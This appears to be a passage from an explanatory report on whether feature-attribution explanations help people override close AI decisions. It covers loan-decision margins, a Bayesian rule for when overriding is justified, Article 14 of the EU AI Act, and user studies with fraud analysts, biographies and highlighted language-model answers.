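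- The method is complete, so that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, so that the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, which neural networks satisfy.
- The baseline lies outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about.

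A model with one input shows why. Suppose the baseline is x = 0, where the output is 0, and the actual input is x = 2, where the output is 1. Every complete method gives x a score of 1, because that is the total change. Yet the output can take very different routes between the two points:

| Output between x = 0 and x = 2 | Effect of raising x slightly above 2, if the trend continues |
|---|---|
| Rises to 1 by x = 1, then stays level | None |
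| Stays at 0 until x = 1, then rises to 1 | The output rises |
| Rises to 3 by x = 1, then falls to 1 | The output falls |

The score is the same in all three cases, so it can't show which way the output would move. The proof applies the same idea to models with many inputs. One can change any function away from the actual input until its scores match those of a function that behaves differently near that input.

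The theorem shows only that such a method can fail for some models. It doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, because they aren't complete. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends defining the task precisely, because running the model repeatedly on the relevant changes can then work better than a more complicated attribution method. For example, someone who wants to know whether a summary would change if a revenue figure were 4% instead of 14% can edit the figure and run the model again.

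ContextCite's success in tests with planted instructions is evidence that it can find such instructions, and the theorem doesn't contradict this. But the theorem is a reason to test the method again before using it for another task, such as predicting the effect of rewording a sentence.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even for extremely simple functions if one group of features is correlated, meaning that its members tend to occur together. The paper proposes scoring groups of features instead. This is also a sensible way to handle redundant sentences, if someone can work out which ones belong together.

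### Reading high and low scores

A high leave-one-out score or ContextCite weight for a passage is a good reason to read it before the others, especially if the answer looks wrong, but it isn't evidence that the passage is true. One bright word on a saliency map of a long prompt is weaker evidence of what influenced the answer, and deleting the word is a quick way to check.

A low score has more possible explanations. If a passage clearly supports the answer but scores near zero, a user can learn more by changing all the copies of the fact together:

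| What the user does | What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes every copy of the fact | The answer changes or becomes much less likely | The copies had hidden one another's influence |
| Deletes every copy of the fact | The answer stays the same | The model can supply the fact from memory |
| Changes the fact in every copy | The answer follows the change | The model takes the fact from the document when it is there |
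| Changes the fact in every copy | The answer stays the same | The model relies on memory, or the change was too implausible |

Finding every copy of a fact is hard. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) masked every block of text that contained the fact's key words, but only 86 of the 313 additional blocks overlapped a confirmed copy. Masking so much extra text can change the answer for other reasons. Until someone has made these checks, a low score doesn't justify concluding that the answer was invented or that the passage can be ignored.

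## The argument that explanations let people override close decisions

In a close decision, a small correction can change the outcome, so even rough attribution scores might be useful. A model that approves or refuses loan applications has a decision boundary, which is the set of inputs at which its decision switches. The whole boundary may be too complicated for anyone to understand, but near one application it may be simple enough to describe with a few weighted factors. If the model narrowly refuses that application, those factors show what tipped the decision. A loan officer who knows that one of them is mistaken, or has nothing to do with repaying a loan, can override the refusal. The officer may need only one relevant fact that the model lacked, and doesn't have to understand the whole model or be better than it at judging loans in general.

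This argument seems to have no standard statement. Its parts come from researchers who were mostly arguing for something else.

### Simple boundaries and grounds for objecting

In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018) assume that a model's decision boundary can be arbitrarily complicated overall but is probably clear and simple near each case. The LIME paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on a similar idea. Pedreschi and colleagues reason that if the boundary were complicated around every training case, the model would probably have memorised quirks of its training data and would do badly on new cases. But a model can do well on new cases even if the boundary is complicated around a few of them. Those few may well be the close ones, because only close cases have a boundary nearby.

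Vlassopoulos, van Erven and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary*, argue that explanations should describe the nearest part of the boundary. Someone who has failed to get a mortgage may not care that a better credit score would have cut their estimated risk of default from 0.62 to 0.61, but would like to know what would have changed the bank's decision. Their method has three steps:

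1. Find the most similar training cases that received the opposite decision, and search along the line from the current case to each of them for the point where the decision switches.
2. Choose the nearest of these points, generate artificial cases around it, and record the model's decision on each.
3. Fit a linear formula to these decisions. Its weights show which combination of changes would switch the decision soonest.

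On several standard tabular datasets, this method approximated the nearest boundary better than LIME, which samples around the case itself. On celebrity photographs, it showed that blur and open mouths were improperly affecting a classifier's decisions.

The idea that an explanation can give people grounds to object comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the facts that would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. In the paper's example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured it. Such explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change before they apply again.

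Wachter and colleagues' main example of such grounds is inaccurate data. European data protection law lets people correct their records, but the researchers read it as not requiring a company to reveal which records had mattered most, so a person might have had to check tens of thousands of items. An applicant who knows that income was decisive can check that figure first. Wachter and colleagues were writing about the person affected by the decision, not an employee reviewing it, and they didn't restrict the idea to close decisions.

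They also argued that the law contained no binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since considered the case of a customer whom an Austrian phone company turned down after an automated credit check. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people are entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge such a decision.

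The three aims can conflict. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of age. The applicant would have got the loan if they were five to ten years younger, or if they owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more. The explanation about debt and income is more practical, but it hides the role of age, which mattered most and which the applicant might have grounds to contest. A bank that chooses which explanation to show can therefore steer people away from objecting.

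Jessica Hullman (2023), reporting on a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, similarly argues that a company has little motive to reveal its actual reason for refusing a loan, and that different attribution methods can give very different explanations of the same prediction. The argument for override is therefore more convincing when applied to a bank's own loan officers, as long as the bank wants them to find its mistakes.

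### A refusal by 0.2

Suppose a model adds up four contributions and approves an application if the total is above zero:

| Factor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 |
| Short time in current job | −0.9 |
| Repayment record | +0.5 |
| Employment gap | −1.0 |
| Total | −0.2 |

The margin is how far a case's score lies from the decision boundary. Here it is only 0.2, on the side of refusal. The loan officer knows that the employment gap was parental leave and decides that it is irrelevant. Without the gap's contribution, the total is +0.8, which means approval. The officer doesn't have to be exactly right, because any contribution above −0.8 for parental leave would still lead to approval.

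Another applicant has the same employment gap but a total of −3.0. Removing the gap raises the total to −2.0, which is still a clear refusal. The gap contributes −1.0 on both applications, so the officer needs to see the margin as well as the attributions.

In a close decision, more than one factor could usually have changed the outcome. Without the −0.9 for a short time in the current job, the first applicant's total would have been +0.7, but a slightly higher income would also have been enough. The officer singles out the employment gap because they know about the parental leave, not because the explanation identifies it as the deciding factor.

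An officer who looks only for negative factors to remove will also err toward approval. If the applicant's income was overstated and should have contributed +0.2 instead of +1.2, correcting both errors brings the total back to −0.2, so the refusal was right.

### How strong the evidence has to be

A simple rule shows when an override is justified. Let p be the probability that the model's recommendation is right, and suppose that it is calibrated, so that 55% of recommendations with p = 0.55 are right. Let L be the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's evidence, meaning how many times more probable that evidence is if the recommendation is wrong than if it is right. By Bayes' rule,

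odds that the recommendation is wrong = L × (1 − p) / p

If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer should override when these odds are above 1, which means when

L > p / (1 − p)

| Probability that the model is right | L must exceed | Equivalent margin in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.6 |

When a model's answer has a 0.55 probability of being right, almost any relevant evidence against it is enough to justify overriding it, but at 0.95 the evidence has to be 19 times more probable if the model is wrong than if it is right.

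If the loan model's total is the calibrated log-odds that the applicant will repay, this rule and the earlier subtraction are the same calculation. A total of −0.2 means the refusal has a 0.55 probability of being right. Removing the employment gap adds 1.0 to the log-odds, which corresponds to an L of about 2.7. This is more than the 1.2 needed for the first applicant but far less than the 20 needed for the applicant at −3.0.

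The reviewer's evidence has to be independent of the information the model has already used. If the application form had a box for parental leave and the model had used that answer, the officer would count the same fact twice.

Costs are rarely equal in lending. Suppose that a loan nobody repays costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer. The bank should then approve only applicants whose probability of repaying is above 5/6, or about 83%. L must exceed 5p / (1 − p) to justify overriding a refusal, where p is the probability that the refusal is right. For an applicant with an 80% chance of repaying, p is 0.2 and the threshold for L is 5 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 1.25. This decision is close, even though the applicant will probably repay, because 80% is near the bank's 83% cutoff.

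The rule also complicates the idea of overreliance. Suppose a recommendation has a 0.95 probability of being right, and a reviewer has evidence against it with an L of 2.7. Given that evidence, the recommendation has about a 12% chance of being wrong, so the reviewer should accept it. Most studies would count the acceptances that turn out to be mistakes as overreliance. Hullman objects that this penalises people for decisions that were reasonable when they made them.

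### Confident mistakes and confidence scores

Many mistakes are far from the decision boundary. Suppose a bank's model decides 1,000 applications, of which 100 are close decisions with a 55% chance of being right and the other 900 have a 95% chance. The model will make about 45 mistakes in each group, so an officer who reviews only the close decisions can correct at most about half of the mistakes. Still, close decisions are wrong nine times as often as the others (45% against 5%), which is a good reason to review them first.

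An explanation can also expose a mistake in a decision that was not close. If a clerk enters an income of £3,000 instead of £30,000, the error itself may push the application far from the decision boundary. The officer can reverse the decision only if the correction is larger than the margin, whether or not the decision was close. Wachter and colleagues' advice to look for inaccurate data is useful in both cases.

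Sometimes an explanation gives people a reason to distrust the model's confidence. Pedreschi and colleagues describe an image classifier that recognised a wolf solely by the snow in the background. Such a model might label a husky in the snow as a wolf with high confidence. Even if it is right on 95% of all pictures it labels with that confidence, a person who learns that it relies on snow has good reason to expect lower accuracy when the animal might be a husky.

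The confidence score may also be wrong. Vlassopoulos and colleagues point out that developers usually train classifiers to make accurate decisions, not to estimate probabilities, and that the probabilities are often uncalibrated. If a model is right only 80% of the time when its score is 0.95, L needs to exceed 4, not 19, and a reviewer who trusts the score will override too rarely.

When the confidence score is reliable, it can identify close decisions without any explanation. A bank could send every application with a small margin to an officer. If officers judging these cases from scratch are right 70% of the time and the model is right 55% of the time, this alone raises accuracy on them to 70%. Explanations are worth adding only if they raise accuracy further or save the officers time. Experiments on overrides should therefore compare reviewers who see only the confidence score with reviewers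 who also see explanations.

The best reply is that the officer can't tell from a score of −0.2 what to check. If the file is hundreds of pages long, a list of influential factors could lead the officer straight to the employment gap. But if the file is a single page with four factors, the officer could probably check them all without one.

### What the officer has to know

The −1.0 shows that the model counted the employment gap against the applicant. It doesn't show whether there was a gap, why it happened, or whether gaps predict missed payments. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh separate questions about how a model behaves from questions about the world, and attribution provides answers only to the first kind. Wachter and colleagues give the example of somebody who thinks a person is trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn, which may be an accurate explanation of the belief even though the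 belief is baseless.

The argument for override relies on the person to supply the missing knowledge about the world. Seeing that a belief depends on a star sign is useful to anyone who knows that star signs don't predict trustworthiness. The argument therefore applies only to reviewers who know something relevant. An officer who has the same file as the model and no other information will often have little to add.

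A factor can also look irrelevant and still be a good predictor. Income often falls during parental leave, so some parents may be more likely to miss payments afterwards. The officer could therefore be wrong to count the leave as zero. The loan example leaves plenty of room for error, but counting the leave as zero would move an applicant with a total of −0.9 to only +0.1, so even a small effect of parental leave could justify the refusal.

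Some factors are unacceptable even if they predict repayment. If the law forbids a bank to consider age, an officer who sees that age decided the outcome has a reason to override the decision, however accurate the prediction. The rule about L doesn't cover this, because it deals only with the chance of being wrong.

### Contributions that don't add up

The subtraction in the loan example assumes that each factor has a fixed effect. Language models and many other models combine information in more complicated ways. The employment gap and the short time in the current job might carry much the same information, since both could result from the same period of leave. The table compares the additive model with one that applies most of the penalty if either factor is present. Both models give a total of −0.2 for the full application.

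| Negative factors left in the application | Additive model | Overlapping model |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Short time in current job only | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Employment gap only | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Neither | +1.7 | +1.7 |

The two models have identical Shapley values, −1.0 for the gap and −0.9 for the short time in the job. But removing the gap leads to approval in the additive model and a narrow refusal in the overlapping one. An officer who relied on subtracting the gap's Shapley value would expect the overlapping model to approve at +0.8, when it would still refuse. The parental leave explains both factors, so removing both is probably the better correction.

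Researchers can extend Shapley values to score pairs, triples and larger groups of factors separately. According to Hullman, von Luxburg presented a proof that the explanation is faithful once it includes groups as large as the largest interaction in the model. But 20 factors form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so an explanation short enough to read has to average over most of these interactions.

Even with a single factor, a simple formula can mislead. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curved score at the same point, using ranges of different widths, and some of the lines rose while others fell. The line for the narrowest range predicted a score of −10 at an input of −2.5, where the actual score was 91.5. When they searched the curve itself, they found that an input of 2.15 would bring the score down to −10.

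As with the revenue figure earlier, the best response is to change the fact and run the model again. The officer then needs the attribution only as a guide to which facts are worth changing. It also matters less whether the boundary is simple, because the new run shows directly whether the decision changes. The officer still has to judge which correction is right and whether to believe the model's new answer.

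### A language model that approves or refuses

Suppose the bank gives a language model an applicant's letter and asks it to reply with one word, "approve" or "refuse". The model now has a decision boundary, where the two words are equally probable. The margin is

m = log p("approve" | letter) − log p("refuse" | letter)

with a negative number meaning refusal. The letter says that the applicant was out of work from March to December. With invented probabilities, changing that sentence might give these results:

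| Sentence about the gap | "approve" | "refuse" | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.2 |
| Deleted | 0.56 | 0.25 | +0.8 |
| Changed to say that the applicant was on parental leave | 0.42 | 0.38 | +0.1 |

The remaining probability is on other words. Deleting the sentence changes m by 1.0, so its contrastive leave-one-out score is −1.0, as in the loan example. Changing the sentence is more informative for the officer, because it gives the model the true reason for the gap. The model would then narrowly approve, although the leave would still count against the applicant. If the officer is sure that parental leave is irrelevant, deleting the sentence is the better guide.

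These probabilities measure how likely the model is to write each word, which differs from how likely it is to be right. Here, "refuse" has 55% of the two words' combined probability. To use this figure as p in the override rule, the bank would have to compare such figures with the outcomes of earlier cases. That is difficult for refusals, because the bank usually doesn't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid the loan.

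If the program draws its answer at random from these probabilities, 45% of the runs that output either word will output "approve". An explanation of one refusal could make the decision look more settled than it is. Showing the officer both probabilities would prevent this.

Close decisions are harder to identify in free text, because it has no single boundary between outcomes. A model that writes a page of advice can express a refusal in thousands of ways, or recommend a smaller loan instead. It may also give its reasons before its decision. Suppose it is equally likely to begin with "The stable income is reassuring", which nearly always leads to approval, or "The employment gap raises concerns", which nearly always leads to refusal. The margin is large by the time the model states its decision, even though approval and refusal were about equally likely when it started writing. An officer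 who looked only at the final word would not recognise this as a close decision.

The bank could generate the advice 20 times and count the approvals and refusals. If 11 answers refuse and nine approve, the decision is close. The officer could then edit the sentence about the gap and see whether the count changes, although measuring a small effect would take many more than 20 answers. This works because the bank needs a choice between two options. For a summary, a reviewer would have to pick out one claim at a time, such as whether revenue rose or fell, and each claim would have its own boundary.

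### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also relies on people being able to interpret and override AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

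- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

The article mentions interpretation and override together but doesn't say that one improves the other. It requires that people be able to override outputs, which doesn't ensure that they will override the right ones. It doesn't prescribe attribution scores or any other kind of explanation, or require the system to show its margin.

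For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation can supply the independent evidence that the override rule requires, even when nobody can explain why the model selected a particular face.

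As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. For most systems already in use on those dates, the rules will apply only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

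Missing technical standards are one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

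## Reviewers shown the features behind a prediction

Several experiments partly test the argument for override. In each, a classifier made a recommendation, and people saw which features had influenced it and could accept or override it. A full test would use close decisions, include a group that saw only the recommendation and the model's confidence, and count overrides of right and wrong recommendations separately. None of these experiments does all three, and most of their results go against the argument.

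### Overriding because of gendered words

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 people online to judge from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher. Each person judged 14 biographies with the help of a classifier's recommendations, and earned a small bonus for every right answer. The researchers divided the participants at random into three groups:

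- One group saw only the recommendations.
- One group also saw highlighted words from a classifier that used only job-related words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten".
- One group also saw highlighted words from a classifier that used only words associated with gender. These included "husband" and "wife", but also less obvious ones such as "dance" and "engineering".

The researchers chose biographies on which the two classifiers agreed, so all three groups received the same recommendations. Eight recommendations were right and six were wrong. All six mistakes followed gender stereotypes, as the classifiers labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

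*When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's University of Texas summary of the study, reports that participants overrode the recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when gendered words were highlighted than when job-related words were. Over 14 biographies, that is about 0.6 extra overrides per person. These overrides were no more accurate. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with job-related words and 58.0% with gendered words, and the differences were not statistically significant. Accepting every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

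The gendered words gave people a reason to distrust the classifier but didn't help them tell which recommendations were wrong, because the words appeared in every biography in that group whether the recommendation was right or not. The likelihood ratio L in the override rule is therefore 1, which never justifies overriding a recommendation that is more likely right than wrong.

The design guaranteed part of this result by making the two sets of recommendations identical. On a larger set of biographies, the gendered classifier was less accurate than the other. Learning that a classifier relies on gender is therefore much more useful for deciding whether to use the classifier than for deciding whether a particular woman is a teacher.

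A reviewer may also override a prediction because they consider using gender wrong in itself, regardless of its effect on accuracy. It then matters whether the mistakes fall more on women or men. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers, but only 21.9% of the men professors. In the group that saw gendered words highlighted, the gap fell from about 19 percentage points to 9.7. Participants in that group made the mistake less often with women and more often with men, and their overrides did not reduce errors overall.

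The job-related highlights were more worrying because they widened the gap. Participants also rated the classifier with these highlights as fairer (3.53 out of 5, against 2.54 for the one with gendered highlights), although both had made the same stereotyped mistakes. A saliency map that shows only income and repayment history could reassure a loan officer in the same way. Among participants who saw highlights, those who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations and those who gave the highest overrode 31%, but the ratio of good overrides to bad ones did not depend on the rating.

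Schoeffer and colleagues excluded any biography for which either classifier gave a probability above 80% (a margin of about 1.4 in log-odds), so none of the recommendations was very confident. They did not report separate results for the closest cases.

### Fraud analysts and uncertain purchases

A large online retailer uses a model to score each purchase from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. It automatically approves most purchases that score below 500 and declines those above 617, and human analysts review the ones in between. Two studies, with the same three professional analysts, tested whether explanations help with these decisions.

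The earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used only purchases from the review band. The analysts first saw the purchase data alone, then also the model's score, and finally also the six features that had influenced the score most. These features came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Accuracy was 62.0% with the data alone, 51.0% when the score was added, and between 56.5% and 59.7% when the features were added too.

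Explanations therefore seemed to offset most of the harm from the score. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues describe this gain as statistically significant in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions:

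- Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, its actual rate, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300.
- Two new conditions used fake explanations. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts such as the seconds in the time of purchase.
- The main measure was the money lost through wrong decisions.

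The researchers estimated that approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer three times its value. Declining a legitimate one costs 0.8 times its value, and approving it earns four times its value once future purchases are included. The measure, called percent dollar regret, is

regret = (0.8 × legitimate purchases declined + 3 × fraudulent purchases approved) / (4 × all legitimate purchases)

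with each purchase counted at its dollar value. Suppose 100 purchases have the same value and 15 are fraudulent. An analyst who approves everything is right 85% of the time, which is better than the real analysts managed in any condition. But the regret is (3 × 15) / (4 × 85), or 13%, which is worse than theirs.

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
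| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 66 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 58 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 |

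The score saved time, mostly because analysts passed fewer purchases to senior colleagues, and each referral counted as a ten-minute delay. It also raised accuracy, but regret hardly changed because analysts caught about the same share of the fraud. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure of decision quality. SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision.

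The earlier benefit may have disappeared because analysts in the second study did well with the score alone. In the first study, analysts who saw only the score did no better than a coin toss, which left much more room for improvement. The share of fraud probably contributed to this difference, because analysts approved most purchases in both studies, which is a poor policy when half are fraudulent and a much better one when 15% are. The new measure does not explain the lost benefit, since explanations did not clearly improve ordinary accuracy either. The original gain could also have been chance.

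Analysts said they were sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. Fake explanations did not have this effect, and analysts rated the information they were given as much worse when it included them. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but their decisions were about equally good with both. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) cites other studies in which explanations increased people's confidence, and notes that greater confidence need not improve their decisions.

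The study had only three analysts, who saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. About 75 fraudulent purchases per condition may also have been too few to detect a moderate benefit or harm. Neither study reported separate results for purchases nearest the cutoffs. Still, this is the best available evidence on experts reviewing close decisions, and it gives no sign that explanations help more than the score alone.

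### What leads people to override

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied why people override models by asking 26 people to think aloud. Half judged whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half judged which of five occupations the author of a biography had. Each person judged 16 cases alone, then again with a model's recommendations, 10 of which were right and six wrong.

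For half of the cases, participants saw feature weights from LIME. For the rest, they saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. Chen and colleagues identified three ways in which people came to override:

1. They already had a strong view of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers who haul private goods are often well paid, and decided to ignore the model.
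2. They disagreed with the explanation, for instance because it gave too little weight to age.
3. They saw a sign that the model was unreliable on this case, such as a mistake on a similar one.

The first needs no explanation, only knowledge that the model lacks or has used badly. The second is closest to the argument for override, but it often led to mistakes. Some participants rejected correct recommendations because they disagreed with the exact weight of one feature. Others found the highlighted words meaningless but accepted wrong recommendations anyway.

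People shown feature weights were right 60.6% of the time on incomes and 64.4% on occupations, about the same as people working alone (61.1% and 60.0%) or the model (62.5%). People shown similar cases were right about 71% of the time on both tasks. The next table shows how often the final answer was right for the two tasks combined.

| Person's first answer | Model's recommendation | With feature weights | With similar cases |
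|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 42% | 63% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% | 25% |
| Right | Right | 94% | 100% |
| Wrong | Right | 71% | 62% |

Participants who were right at first kept their answer only 42% of the time when the model was wrong and they saw feature weights. Some said the coloured words made them think less or skim the rest of the biography. No group saw the recommendation without an explanation, so part of this effect may come from the recommendation itself.

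Similar cases have an important advantage over feature weights because their true answers are facts about the world, while feature weights describe only the model. On 23 occasions the model had been wrong about both similar cases. Its recommendation was wrong all 23 times, but participants reached the right answer on 20 of them. They were not simply copying the similar cases' true answers, since that would have given an overall accuracy of only 60% to 63%.

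Chen and colleagues did not split their results by the model's confidence. As a rough substitute, they marked cases in which the feature weights for and against the recommendation nearly cancelled out, which suggests a small margin. Across both tasks, the recommendation was wrong in 41 of these 64 cases, compared with 37 of the other 144.

| Feature weights | Wrong recommendations | Participants who reached the right answer despite them |
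|---|---|---|
| Nearly balanced | 41 | 9 (22%) |
| Clearly on one side | 37 | 7 (19%) |

According to the argument for override, people should correct mistakes much more easily when the weights are nearly balanced. These participants did hardly better in such cases, and Chen and colleagues report that only a few of them recognized the balance as a warning. Participants were 61% accurate on the income task. They would have been 69% accurate if they had rejected every recommendation with nearly balanced weights and accepted the rest. The numbers are small, and the researchers had deliberately included many wrong recommendations. Still, the balance was a warning that a plain confidence score might have made easier to see.

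Most participants were highly educated and had experience with machine learning. They differed on which kind of explanation they preferred, and seven of the 11 who preferred feature weights did better with similar cases.

### Loans and job applications, split by confidence

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) varied the model's confidence directly. They reanalysed data from 146 people who judged loan applications and 96 who screened job candidates. Everyone saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw how much each feature had contributed to the recommendation, while others saw what the researchers call a model-centric explanation.

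For job candidates, the second kind of explanation described how the model behaves in general. For loans, it was an if-then rule from the Anchors method, which explains single predictions, as the first kind does. So only the job-screening data compare local explanations with model-wide ones.

When the recommendation was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people decided correctly. Local explanations raised those odds by 46%, with about the same effect at low and high confidence. But deciding correctly in these cases meant accepting the recommendation, so local explanations may have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. The results for wrong recommendations would show whether this happened, but the paper reports them only for low-confidence recommendations, which account for 133 decisions.

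The argument for override is about decisions like these 133. The effect of local explanations on them depended on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with low scores copied the wrong recommendation less often with local explanations than with model-centric ones (11% against 28%), while people with high scores copied it more often (24% against 17%).

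This result is weak evidence. It only just reached statistical significance, and the percentages don't fit the paper's own regression, which implies copying rates between 62% and 81% for job screening. The original analyses also found no such pattern. The loan study, *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), found no significant difference in accuracy between people with low and high scores. Cau and Spano's job-screening study (2025), titled *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared four kinds of explanation that people could request and found no significant differences in accuracy or overreliance.

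The loan study had 288 participants and included a group that saw the model's output without an explanation. Feature-based explanations did not improve accuracy compared with the other forms of AI help. Counterfactual explanations improved it, although participants found them harder to understand. At least part of this gain came from people accepting more of the model's correct recommendations.

The loan paper describes a 2020 experiment on predicting incomes in which people shown confidence scores followed confident recommendations more often, but their decisions did not become more accurate. It also describes a stock-trading experiment in which people shown similar examples were more likely to follow a confident but wrong model than people shown feature weights. The advantage of similar cases in the think-aloud study may therefore depend on the task, or on whether the examples reveal the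 model's mistakes.

### From classifiers to language models

These experiments used small classifiers, but some of the lessons should apply to language models. In the biography study, the classifiers were simple enough for the highlights to describe them accurately, yet people still could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. More faithful attribution scores for language models would therefore not be enough by themselves to help people spot errors. Sensible-looking highlights could also reassure people about a language model's answer, since that effect depends on the reader, not the kind of model.

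The models in the biography and think-aloud studies were wrong on about 40% of the cases people saw, and language models may have a different error rate. If a language model is right 95% of the time, general distrust does far more damage, because about 95 of every 100 overrides made without regard to whether the answer is right would reject a right answer.

Most of the inputs were also short. The biographies in the first study had 50 to 100 words, so people could read them in full. A language model's answer may draw on hundreds of pages, and attribution could then save a reviewer a long search. The fraud analysts had the most material to look through, and explanations did not make them faster. In interviews, though, they suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen to direct them to the relevant information.

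Perhaps the most important difference is that people can often check a language model's answer against its source. Highlighting the word "research" doesn't prove that someone is a professor. But if the answer gives March as the end of a contract and the highlighted clause gives May, the reader has found the mistake, even if the model didn't rely on that clause.

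## People checking language-model answers with highlighted facts

In the most informative experiment on highlighting, highlights made people faster at checking a language model's answers against their source, but also made them accept more wrong answers. Links to sources, and sentences picked out by a second model, have done better. None of these experiments used attribution scores measured from the model that gave the answer, so they show how highlighting affects readers but not how faithful highlighting would.

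### Tags that the model writes itself

Highlighted Chain of Thought is a way of prompting a model to colour-code its own reasoning. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *HoT*. It has four steps:

1. The prompt shows the model eight worked examples, followed by the user's question.
2. The model repeats the question and puts numbered tags around the facts it treats as important.
3. It writes out its reasoning and answer, and puts the matching tag around each phrase that uses one of those facts.
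4. A program turns the tags into colours, so a fact has the same colour in the question and the answer.

To make the worked examples, the researchers first tagged 15 questions and answers by hand. They marked a phrase in a question if nobody could answer the question without it. This resembles a leave-one-out test, but they judged it by reading, without measuring anything in a model. GPT-4o then used these 15 tagged pairs to tag the examples for each set of questions.

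The tags are generated text, like the "[1]" after "Berlin" in the earlier example, so they may not match what the answer depended on. Tagging does seem to help the models, raising accuracy by about 2.6 percentage points on both arithmetic and question answering across five models from 2024. But when the researchers moved the answer tags in the worked examples to random phrases, the models still did 1.2 points better than with ordinary reasoning. The improvement in accuracy is therefore not evidence that the colours show what the model relied on.

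### Faster checks and more missed errors

Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading problems were right. Each student judged 10 answers, drawn from a pool of 60 right and 60 wrong ones. The researchers randomly assigned each student to see highlights in all 10 answers or in none. They made the plain versions by deleting the highlighting tags, so the wording was the same with or without highlights. Students had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

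| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.26 s | 62.38 s |
| Right answers recognised (standard deviation) | 84.48% (20.28) | 78.82% (28.26) |
| Wrong answers recognised (standard deviation) | 54.83% (30.13) | 72.21% (21.99) |

Highlights cut checking time by about a quarter. But students with highlights accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without them. If right and wrong answers count equally, overall accuracy fell from 75.5% without highlights to 69.7% with them.

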